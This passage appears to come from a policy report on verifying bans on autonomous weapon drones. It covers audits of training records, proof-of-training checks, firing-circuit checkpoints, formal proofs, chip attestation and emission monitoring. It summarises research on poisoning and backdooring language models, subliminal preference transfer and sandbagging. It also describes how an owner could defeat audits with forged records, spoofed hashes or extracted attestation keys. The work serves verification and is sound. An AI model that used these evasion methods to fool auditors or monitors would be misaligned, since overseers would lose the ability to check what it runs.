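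The inspectors should get only the access and time that the treaty would give them. Few of the drones should be forbidden ones, and the inspectors should not know how many, because inspectors who expect half the drones to be forbidden will be too quick to accuse. They would also need to give reasons that a sceptical outsider could follow. The institute's game had a similar rule, and an accusation against a state would need at least as much support.

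The trial would have to be large. By the 3/n rule, inspectors who catch all of 30 forbidden drones can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 10% of similar ones. To show that they would accuse fewer than 1% of honest owners, they would have to clear about 300 permitted drones without a mistake. AI agents could do much of the repetition, as in AuditBench. But 30 copies of the same trick would show only whether the inspectors can find that trick, so the red team would have to invent many different ones.

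Rival states could supply the red teams for each other's inspectors, since they have the skill and a strong motive to try hard. But a state that used its best concealment method in the trial would teach the inspectors to find it, so it would probably save that method for its own drones.

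## Training records and training data

In most blind trials, the auditors examined only the finished model, not the files left behind when the red team trained the planted behaviour into it. An auditor with outside-the-box access can ask the drone's owner for the training files, which may show what the owner was trying to build.

### What each record could show

If the owner has trained the drone to choose human targets by itself, various records might reveal this, though the owner could offer an innocent explanation for most of them.

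| Record | What might give the drone away | What the owner could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and labels | Labels that rank people as targets, such as "armed, attack first" | The ranking only sorts the boxes on the operator's screen |
| Training code | The network has an output for "fire" | The output only times the shot after the operator has selected someone |
| Intermediate versions | The network starts ranking people after a late round of fine-tuning | The update was a routine improvement |
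| Reward definitions | Points for hitting a person whom no operator selected | The simulator was modelling enemy drones |
| Compute logs | A long training run that no declared network accounts for | The run was a failed experiment |
| Purchase orders | An order for thousands of labelled pictures of soldiers | They show the owner's own troops, whom the drone must avoid |

The reward definition would probably be the strongest evidence. In reinforcement learning, software practises a task, often in a simulator, and a program called the reward definition awards points for good results. If it awards points for hitting a person whom no operator selected, somebody wrote that rule, and an inspector could read it in the program but not in the finished network. Training records are therefore most useful for checking compliance with rules about what a system was designed to do, such as the ICRC's proposed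 ban on weapons designed to target humans.

The owner could edit the files or hand over the records of a harmless network. So the auditor first has to establish that the records belong to the network being audited.

### Tying a network to its data

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to do this for a different purpose. A company could prove that it had trained a model by producing the training records, and a checker would re-run parts of the training to see whether the records were genuine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to rules on large AI models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then developed and tested a set of checks. For the drone's recogniser, the procedure would go roughly like this:

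1. Before training, the owner computes a hash of every labelled picture (a short code that changes if the picture changes but doesn't reveal it). The owner gives these to the auditor, along with hashes of the training code and settings.
2. A public formula turns the pictures' hashes into a random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the order in which it will see the pictures.
3. During training, the owner regularly saves the weights and gives the auditor a hash of each saved version, called a checkpoint.
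4. Once the auditor has all the hashes, he or she picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The owner supplies the pictures and checkpoints for these segments, and the auditor compares them with the hashes.
5. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, trains it on the same pictures in the same order, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

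Because of the seed, changing a single picture changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the other pictures. This stops an owner who already has a forbidden network from working backwards to find harmless pictures, or convenient starting weights, that seem to lead to it.

Whoever re-runs the training needs the owner's pictures and weights. Shavit proposes re-running it on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so the auditor learns the results of the checks but never sees the files. The same cluster could run programs that search the pictures and labels for anything the rule forbids. Zero-knowledge proofs can certify each training step without revealing the data, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes them as requiring a lot of computation.

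### How many segments to re-run

If the owner has faked a fraction s of the segments and the auditor re-runs k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the owner has faked a tenth of the segments, 30 re-runs would have a 96% chance of including a faked one, but only a 3% chance if the owner has faked one segment in 1,000. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) got results that roughly matched this formula on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The formula assumes that the owner can't predict which segments the auditor will pick.

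Auditors re-run only a sample of training segments because re-running all of them takes as much compute as the original training, which is too much to do often for a large language model. But the drone's recogniser has only a few million weights, so an auditor could probably re-run every segment.

### When honest runs disagree

Even if the owner is honest, the auditor will usually get slightly different weights. Chips round their results, and different chips add numbers in different orders. With four significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 if the chip adds from left to right, rounding each time, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers first. These differences grow over many training steps.

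The auditor therefore has to decide how much mismatch to accept. Nguyen and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

mismatch = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W − W₀‖

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start, W is the owner's checkpoint at the end and W′ is the auditor's result. A generous limit gives a cheat room to steer the network, while a strict one leads to accusations against honest owners.

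In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set the limit by running the same honest training on different chips and measuring how much the results differ. They compare gradients instead of weights, because the rule that turns gradients into new weights can shrink the signs of tampering. In their tests on language, vision and image-generating models, no attack succeeded against *OVIG*. One of the attacks, which tried to alter particular answers while keeping its changes within the limit, defeated each of three older methods in at least one setting, including Choi and colleagues' method. The checks added 14.3% to the computation for one language model, not counting the honest runs that set the limit.

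When Su and colleagues reused a limit under changed conditions, such as different data or chips, the method wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average. If such errors are independent, an auditor who re-runs 200 segments will flag about one honest owner in ten. After a single mismatch, the auditor should therefore do another re-run before accusing anyone.

### Undeclared additions

Choi and colleagues also found a cheaper test that can cover every segment. A network does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

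M(d, W) = (average error on examples kept out of training) − (error on d)

If the owner used the declared data, M should rise at the first checkpoint after the network trained on d. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments on a small language model, the test exposed records spliced together from two training runs, checkpoints forged by averaging others, and claims to have used data the model was never trained on.

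The test can't reveal extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to try. Large additions leave other traces. When the researchers added 5% computer code to a segment of ordinary web text, the weights moved suspiciously far during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the problem. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and that the method can't detect planted backdoors. For a drone with a small recogniser, re-running every segment would help catch modest additions, but it might miss a change small enough to pass for rounding error.

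Their method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the system generates its own data during training, so nobody can commit to the data in advance. This is unfortunate, because an auditor might find evidence of a prohibited function in the reward definition.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that training code could appear to train a network while copying finished weights from a file labelled as training data. They suggest checking that the code can change the weights only through the usual gradient-based updates.

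*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that is much better at detecting additions. A program records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random 1% of the updates during training. In the paper's tests, this almost always detected attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model. The method lengthened the training of a language model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. An auditor can also use the records to check whether the trainer used a particular example.

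However, the recording program runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption seems reasonable if the trainer is a researcher who wants a place on their public leaderboard, but optimistic if the trainer is an army.

### Training runs nobody declared

A proof of training data shows where a declared network came from, but not whether the owner trained others. To find undeclared runs, Shavit proposes that specialised AI chips occasionally log a hash of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask for the training records behind each hash. He estimates that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

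This system wouldn't cover the drone's recogniser. Shavit gives vision models for terrorist drones as an example of the small-scale training it can't cover, because such training often needs only a few consumer graphics cards. He rejects extending the system to those cards because that would mean policing private citizens' computers. Other proposals also leave out the drone. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on general-purpose systems and leaves narrower ones to other researchers.

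The recogniser is small, so it takes little compute to re-run but is also easy to train in secret. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring a valid training record for every network that inspectors find on a drone. A network without one would then be a violation, whatever it does. Shavit would similarly treat an owner's refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt. Inspectors would still have to find out which network the drone runs.

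### Pictures with an innocent use

Even if the records are genuine and complete, finding 200,000 pictures of people in them proves very little. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to learn from pictures of people, and a rescue drone needs pictures of people seen from above, lying down, half covered or in the dark. A prohibited drone needs the same pictures as the rescue drone, and a network trained for rescue would probably find soldiers in a trench quite well.

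Labels can be more revealing, but they are ambiguous too. A label for "surrendering" could help a system warn an operator not to fire, but it would be at least as useful to a drone that decides for itself whether to fire.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to audit a large dataset. The auditor could check whether its statistics look as expected, have the owner show where a random sample of the data came from, or use another AI model to search for suspicious examples. The auditor could also compare the data with a set of examples known to be clean, but this can easily fail. *SAGE* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, five such methods collapsed once attackers had poisoned less than 1% of the "clean" set. One did worse than random guessing when just one of 100 images was poisoned. An auditor who uses this method should therefore not accept the clean examples from the owner.

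### A few bad documents

An auditor can also overlook harmful data because there is so little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

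The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more documents. The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' 260 billion tokens of training text. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, that text is 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

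A program could search all the documents and would easily find gibberish, but it might miss documents that teach something subtler. A proof of training data wouldn't help, because it would correctly confirm that the 250 documents were part of the data. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so it is unclear whether 250 pictures could do the same to a drone's recogniser.

### Data that look unrelated

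An auditor could sometimes read every training example and still find no sign of the trait a model picks up from them. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Researchers instruct one language model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although the numbers don't mention any animal. The later paper disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

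The original effect also mostly disappears when the two models have different origins. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a variant without this limitation. They trained several models on short, everyday answers, filtered to remove references to a particular country, religion or politician, and the models still developed a liking for that subject. Eleven defences that inspected or altered the data failed to stop the effect reliably, including a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked and a defence in which a different model reworded every answer. Auditing the trained model sometimes revealed a problem, so checks on data can't replace tests of the model.

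In most of these experiments, all the training examples came from the model with the hidden preference. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that only their number mattered. The experiments transferred preferences through text, so they don't show that a skill such as choosing targets could pass from one image network to another this way.

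### A function without a training run

The owner may not have to train anything. Companies sell networks that detect people in pictures, and researchers release others for free. An engineer can install one on a drone and write a few lines of code that close the firing circuit when the score for "person" exceeds 0.9.

The seller's training records would show an ordinary person detector, because that is all the seller made. The drone's owner would truthfully declare that they had no training data, reward definition or compute log to hand over. There might be an invoice for the detector, unless it was free. The most useful record would be the revision history of the program around the network, which would show who added the lines and when, provided nobody has rewritten that history.

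### Claims that an ability is missing

An owner can also use training records to argue that a system lacks a prohibited function. For example, the owner might declare that a lorry-hunting drone can't target people because its network can't recognise them. The owner may have filtered people out of the training pictures, or used unlearning to remove the ability from a trained network.

A proof of training data can support a claim about filtering if the auditor checks the pictures as well as their labels. A picture labelled "lorry" may also show a driver and people in the background, and the network could learn to represent them even if no picture is labelled "person".

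Records of unlearning are weaker evidence, because they show what the owner did to the network but not whether it worked. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seem only to hide the knowledge, and fine-tuning can bring back a hidden ability with very little effort, as it did with the sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's game.

Filtering training data seems to last longer than safeguards added after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times better than models with those safeguards. The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

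For the drone, an auditor could fine-tune the owner's network on pictures of people and count how many it needs before it recognises them reliably, then repeat the test on a comparison network known never to have been trained on pictures of people. If the comparison network needs 5,000 pictures and the owner's needs 50, the owner's network had probably been trained on people already. If both need 5,000, the owner's claim is credible. But the owner could do the same fine-tuning after the auditor leaves, and 5,000 pictures of people are easy to find. Under a rule on capability, the drone's status would depend on whether such fine-tuning counts as a modest change.

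## Inspecting a weapon's hardware and software

An inspector can trace the commands that reach the drone's firing circuit instead of working out what the drone's network has learned. Mittelsteadt's 2021 proposal describes how engineers could build a weapon to make this tracing possible.

### Open and closed zones

Mittelsteadt divides a weapon into two kinds of zone. A verification zone is a subsystem that the owner opens to inspectors, who may examine its code or hardware to learn where its instructions come from. A quarantine zone stays closed, usually because it contains something secret. Inspectors presume that every quarantine zone contains AI, even if it doesn't, so the owner can keep its secrets but can't benefit from inspectors' uncertainty about what is inside.

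Inspectors would need to see only the drone's firing circuit and whatever sends it commands. The camera, the recogniser and the navigation software could all stay closed. Mittelsteadt thinks states are unlikely to reveal the operating system, which shares out the computer's memory and processing time among the other programs, so that could stay closed too. In his comparison, Apple would much sooner show inspectors the code of the iPhone's flashlight app than the code of the whole phone.

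The drone fails the inspection if a command can reach the firing circuit from a closed zone, since AI might have sent it. The simplest safeguard is an air gap, meaning no physical connection between the two. Where they have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, an interface that every instruction to the open zone must pass through. The checkpoint accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. Its code could be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand, though it might slow the weapon down.

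### Tracing the command to fire

When the operator presses the button, the ground console sends a radio message, and current then flows to the detonator. The inspector has to trace every route by which that current could start. Much depends on whether the console signs its messages by attaching a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key.

| How the drone is wired | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
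| The main computer, which also runs the recogniser, receives the message and closes the circuit | Fails | The main computer is a closed zone and could close the circuit without any message |
| A separate receiver passes unsigned messages to the checkpoint | Fails | The main computer could imitate the operator's message with a small transmitter |
| The main computer receives a signed message and hands it to the checkpoint, which checks the signature | Passes | The main computer can deliver the operator's message but can't write one |
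| The same, but the main computer also stores the key | Fails | It could sign its own commands |
| The checkpoint checks signatures, but a self-destruct wire runs from the battery monitor to the detonator | Fails | The battery monitor is closed, and its software could set off the explosive near a person |

Mittelsteadt gives fuel management as an example of a subsystem that inspectors don't need to see. That is true only if the fuel management subsystem has no wire like the one from the battery monitor.

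The design that passes also needs a serial number on each message, which the checkpoint accepts only once, because the main computer could otherwise save a genuine command and send it again. Each message must also expire after a few seconds, because the computer could otherwise hold a command back until the drone is pointing at somebody else.

Inspectors also have to examine the console. If software on the ground can send the signed message, the drone can receive a valid command that no person gave. Mittelsteadt wants inspectors to trace instructions to a human source, so the open zone has to extend from the detonator to the physical button.

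Keeping the operating system closed to inspectors is a security problem if the checkpoint is a program on the main computer, because an operating system can normally overwrite the programs it runs and might be able to switch on the firing circuit directly. The owner could keep the operating system closed by putting the checkpoint on a separate small chip that has the only wire to the detonator.

### Coordinates but not the order to fire

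For weapons that can't aim without information from a closed zone, Mittelsteadt suggests a "centaur checkpoint", which could let a navigation AI send the weapon target coordinates but not an order to fire. Suppose the drone carried a small gun. The recogniser finds three soldiers in a trench, the software picks one and sends his position through the checkpoint, and the gun turns towards him. A light comes on at the console, the operator presses the button, and the gun fires.

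Inspectors could confirm that this gun never fires without the operator, which may be enough for a rule that a human must decide on the use of force. But they could not verify from this design whether a human or the software selected the target, and most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on that. In this case the software chose the soldier. The checkpoint received coordinates from the software and an order from the console, and it would have received the same two messages whether the operator had studied the picture for a minute or never looked at it.

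A stricter checkpoint could reject coordinates that the console hasn't signed. The operator would have to touch one of the soldiers on the screen and then give the order to fire, the two separate actions Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013. Closed software would still convert the point on the screen into a direction for the gun, and could aim it at the wrong person.

The drone in this example carries its explosive to the target, so whatever steers it during the last few seconds determines who dies. A drone flying at 20 metres per second can cover 100 metres before the operator's command expires if the command is valid for five seconds, and 600 metres if it is valid for thirty.

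An owner could have a lawful reason to want the longer time. If jamming cuts the radio link during the final approach, terminal guidance software can steer the drone the rest of the way to attack a target the operator has already picked. But over 600 metres the software also has far more opportunity to switch to someone else. A treaty would have to set the limit, and inspectors could check it by reading one number in the checkpoint's code.

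### Proving that the checkpoint works

A checkpoint is ordinary code, so engineers can try to prove that it behaves correctly for every possible sequence of messages. The property might be:

circuit closes at time t ⇒ the console signed a "fire" message between t − 5 seconds and t, and no earlier shot used that message

The proof would have to assume that nobody can forge a signature or tamper with the clocks.

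Until recently, proofs about real software took years of expert work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. A computer has checked a proof that, for every input, this code does exactly what its specification says. A checkpoint could need much less code.

AI has made such proofs far quicker to write. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error,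 on every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, a checkpoint with 500 instructions would need about 17,000 lines. Inspectors wouldn't have to read them, because a small program called a proof checker can confirm that every step is valid. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The checker would also reject an invalid proof from a hostile army, so the drone's owner could write the proof and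 the inspectors could run it through a checker they trust.

However, these results don't apply directly to a weapon, because a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. A checkpoint that closed the firing circuit whenever the main computer signaled it to could still be proved never to crash. Verifying the drone requires a proof of the stronger property above, which is closer to what was proved for seL4. Anthropic's project included one proof of this kind, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

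The no-crash proofs also apply to a mathematical model of a computer that runs one single-threaded program at a time. OpenNET lists the model's omissions, including errors from running several threads at once, errors in code loaded while a program runs, and hardware that doesn't work as it should. The owner could avoid the software problems by making the checkpoint a single program with no outside parts. The hardware problem is harder because the owner supplies the chip, and a rigged chip could close the circuit regardless of its program.

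The proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that a chip runs. Programmers write in a more readable language, which a program called a compiler translates into these instructions. A proof about the readable text would be worthless if the compiler had added a way around the checkpoint. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole running program on x86 chips, the kind in most desktop computers. x86 chips are harder to model than the RISC-V chips in Anthropic's project. Verifying a drone with another type of chip would require a model of that type.

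Inspectors should take most care over the specification, because a proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool that had to translate the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement had no counterexample and became provable.

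A dishonest owner could do the same on purpose. Suppose the specification says that the circuit never closes without a signed message "while the drone is in combat mode". If the software never sets combat mode, the owner can prove that the drone meets the specification even if it fires without a signed message. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the specification, and inspectors would have to check that each of its conditions can occur.

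### Why armies might refuse

Inspectors can't verify what a model checkpoint does if they aren't allowed to see it. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) thinks armed forces would reject software inspections as much too intrusive. He adds that even after a successful inspection, the owner could quickly upload a version that attacks autonomously.

Mittelsteadt answers the first objection by proposing to limit inspections to parts that states know about in advance, so they can keep their secrets out of those parts and compete in the others. This is fairly convincing for the checkpoint's code, because a good signature method stays secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Inspectors would learn that jamming could disarm the drone, because it can't fire without a recent command from its operator, but an enemy could infer that from the treaty if the drone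 complies.

The wiring is a greater difficulty because inspectors need to look at connections throughout the drone, including those that leave closed zones, to rule out a hidden wire from the battery monitor to the detonator. They might not have to read any secret code, but they would see more of the machine than the word "quarantine" suggests. Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that opening parts of a weapon increases the risk of cyberattacks and that states may have to accept some loss of security.

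Existing drones would probably fail inspection anyway. Mittelsteadt concedes that many current systems are too interconnected to divide into zones and that their designers didn't plan for checkpoints. He expects states to make the changes gradually as they develop new weapons, and notes that the United States was still making the changes required by the Chemical Weapons Convention more than two decades after it took effect. Small drones don't last that long in a war, so armies could replace them with new designs much sooner if they wanted to.

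### Looking for AI chips

A state that refuses to show any software might still let inspectors look at the hardware. Mittelsteadt suggests that they check for AI chips, which do many multiplications at once, use numbers with fewer digits and keep memory close to the processor. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one elsewhere, AI probably doesn't control it. He considers this less intrusive than inspecting software, since an inspector can't read a chip's secrets by looking at it. But he calls the method blunt and recommends it mainly as a first pass.

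In 2021 he expected the method to improve, citing a McKinsey forecast that specialised chips would soon make up 70% of the chips in AI systems. He inferred that within five years inspectors could clearly identify most such systems by their chips. Those five years have passed, but even a correct forecast would be of little use for predicting cheating, because it concerned the chips that engineers choose for performance. An owner who expects inspectors to look for AI chips has a reason to do without them.

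A small drone may lose little performance by doing without an AI chip. Suppose its image recogniser has 3 million weights and uses each one 100 times per picture, at different places in the image, for a total of 300 million multiplications. An ordinary processor that manages 6 billion multiplications a second could then analyse 20 pictures a second, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second would move only one metre between pictures. Mittelsteadt accepts that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones, so the absence of an AI chip doesn't show that a small drone lacks the prohibited function.

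He has more confidence in the method for large drones, because a military that pays millions for an autonomous system will want the fastest chips, and a slow system may not be much of a threat. The war in Ukraine has made this argument less reassuring. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, and that they need this many because their losses are so high. An army with that many expendable drones can tolerate a slow recogniser that often misses.

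Kallenborn nevertheless considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone isn't autonomous. He may be right about a drone that has to follow several fast targets at once. For simpler weapons, his view fits badly with his own observation that basic programming skills are enough to build one. He mentions hobbyists who have made autonomous paintball turrets at home.

Finding an AI chip in a drone is weak evidence that the drone chooses its own targets. As Kallenborn notes, a drone can use such a chip for terminal guidance while a human still chooses the targets. Inspectors could infer more if the drone had no means of receiving commands, because no operator could then choose its targets after launch. Kallenborn considers this strong evidence of autonomy, although such a drone might also be flying to fixed coordinates entered before launch.

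Hardware inspections would work much better under a broader ban. If a treaty prohibited all armed drones, inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and weapon mounts under the wings. Altmann would prefer such a ban because it would be easier to verify, but about 40 countries already have armed drones and he doesn't expect them to give up the weapons soon.

### New software after the inspection

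Altmann's remaining objection is that the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Nicholas Marsh of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quoted by FlightGlobal, also considers it incredibly difficult to regulate the programs that turn an ordinary aircraft into an autonomous weapon. Mittelsteadt agrees that an inspection offers certainty only in the very short term, so he proposes adding ways to detect later changes, such as keeping a hash of the inspected code. Altmann would instead rely on the sealed records of attacks that he and Gubrud had proposed.

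A checkpoint reduces the problem because the owner can update the recogniser every day without affecting who controls the firing circuit. Only changes to the open zone would require a new inspection. The factory could also store the checkpoint's program in memory that nobody can rewrite. To cheat, the owner would then have to open each drone and replace the chip or solder a wire around it. If that took ten minutes per drone, converting 10,000 drones would take about 1,700 hours of work, which about 200 people could finish in a day. That is fast enough for a war, but unlike a software update, it requires tools, spare parts and about 200 people who know what they are doing to the drones.

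## Checking that the inspected system is the one in use

The owner can change the drone's software as soon as the inspectors leave, so the inspectors need a way to tell whether the drone is still running the software that passed inspection six months earlier.

### Comparing hashes

Mittelsteadt proposes keeping a hash of the approved software. Suppose that at the end of an inspection in March, the inspector runs all of a drone's software, including the weights and the settings file, through a public formula called SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 64-character code. The inspector writes down the code and leaves without a copy of the software. In September, the inspector comes back, picks a drone and repeats the calculation. If the code matches, the software is the same. If the owner has changed even one setting, such as how long the drone waits after losing its radio link, the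 code will look completely different.

The owner writes both the approved software and any forbidden version, and could make meaningless changes to each until the two had the same hash. That would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, too many to be practical unless someone finds a flaw in the hash formula. The inspector could more easily misuse hashes to uncover secrets. If a confidential settings file has only 10,000 possible contents, the inspector can hash them all and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before anyone hashes it.

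A changed hash doesn't show what changed. A harmless improvement to the recogniser changes the hash just as a forbidden one does, so the owner would have to bring every update to the inspectors before installing it. Files that change on every flight, such as maps and logs, can't be included in the hash, so the inspector has to make sure that the drone never runs anything stored in them.

Mittelsteadt imagines a "hashing device" on the drone that occasionally broadcasts the current hash, which would save the inspectors a visit. But if the drone's own computer does the calculation, forbidden software can store the approved 64-character hash and send it on request. Inspectors can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and requesting the hash of that number combined with the software. Forbidden software could still pass this check by keeping a full copy of the approved software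 in spare memory and hashing that copy with the number.

An inspector on site can already check a drone's software by removing the memory chip and reading it with their own equipment. If 1% of a large fleet runs altered software, checking 300 drones at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone. But an owner with a day's notice can reinstall the approved software on all of them before the inspection.

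Another solution is to fill a computer's free memory with random data and then ask for the contents of random locations, because a hidden program would have displaced some of that data. Cankaya describes this method in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. If the drone has a gigabyte of memory and a one-megabyte program is hidden in it, the program displaces a thousandth of the data, so 3,000 random queries have a 95% chance of reaching a location with missing data at least once.

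The answers must also come quickly, or the computer could fetch the missing data from elsewhere. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds but takes one or two microseconds to read another server's. Engineers have only begun to test the method. It also requires the inspector to know how much memory there is, so an extra memory chip hidden under the circuit board would defeat it.

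### Chips that vouch for their software

In remote attestation, a chip hashes the software that the computer loads at startup and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one from the inspection. Ordinary software can't forge the signature because it has no access to the key.

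In data centres, attestation usually comes with an enclave, a protected part of the computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the operating system can't read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent Nvidia AI chips. The main processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report, and the AI chip releases the session keys only after the reports have been verified. The weights, the users' questions and the answers stay protected in memory and on the links between chips. The owner can therefore prove which program is running without showing anyone the weights.

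The signed hash covers only what the computer loaded at launch. If the program reads its weights from a disk afterwards, the auditor has to confirm that the program checks their hash before using them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using enclaves to show that the model an auditor evaluated is the model the owner deployed. It cautions that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and physical attacks published in 2025 support this concern. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced that its researchers had extracted protected information from cloud servers with a device costing less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech recovered secret keys by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Some of these were attestation keys, which an attacker could also use to undermine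 the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. An owner with such a key could sign a statement that the approved software is running when the system is running different software.

All these attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about the Purdue and Georgia Tech research, restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of generative models, also assumes the chips are trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. Excluding them is reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server and worries about hackers or other customers. Under a treaty, though, the suspect owns the building and the server, so it has the physical access needed to tamper with the hardware.

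*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that an enclave's location needs a separate assessment. Inspectors could guard a data centre or put cameras in it, but they can't do that with 10,000 drones in army depots, where technicians open the drones for repairs anyway.

Better chips would help, but not soon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. He estimates that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. He also argues that governance hardware needn't be impossible to tamper with as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That seems the right standard, provided someone inspects the hardware for that evidence.

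### Listening to the processor

A monitor outside the computer doesn't depend on the computer's chips being trustworthy. Electronic devices give off faint radio waves as they work, and the pattern depends on the instructions they are carrying out. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the drone with a sensor that learns its normal patterns after an inspection and raises an alarm if they change. The sensor wouldn't need to read the code. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that detected malware more than 99% of the time, and infers that the same process could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

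In that research, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*, first recorded the emissions of a clean device and cut them into overlapping snippets of a few microseconds each. These formed a dictionary. To monitor a second device, they replaced each snippet of its signal with the closest one in the dictionary and measured how badly the two fitted:

error = average of (observed signal − closest match)²

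If the error rose above a set limit, the monitor reported an intrusion. It needed no examples of malware, because anything unfamiliar would raise the error.

The figure of over 99% is mostly AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen infected run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. On a small test board, AUC was above 99.5% for two kinds of malware, one that floods a network and one that encrypts files. An illicit update to the drone would look more like the third kind of attack in the study, a small change to the program's own code. Khan and colleagues had only 22 infected runs of that kind, across three programs. Catching all of them meant false alarms in up to 1% of clean runs for two programs and up to 12% for the third.

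They got better results on three simple machines: a syringe pump, a temperature controller for a soldering iron, and a robot arm. The change to the temperature controller was only two lines long, about the length of the change needed to make the drone stop waiting for its operator. The monitor caught every attack on all three machines without a false alarm. But each machine had only 25 clean test runs, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11%.

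Several things make the drone a harder case:

- **Noise.** AUC fell from 99.6% to 95% and then to 67% as the researchers added more noise to the signal. A drone has motors and a radio, and flies near jammers. Mittelsteadt also lists power lines, and the wear that changes a chip's emissions over time.
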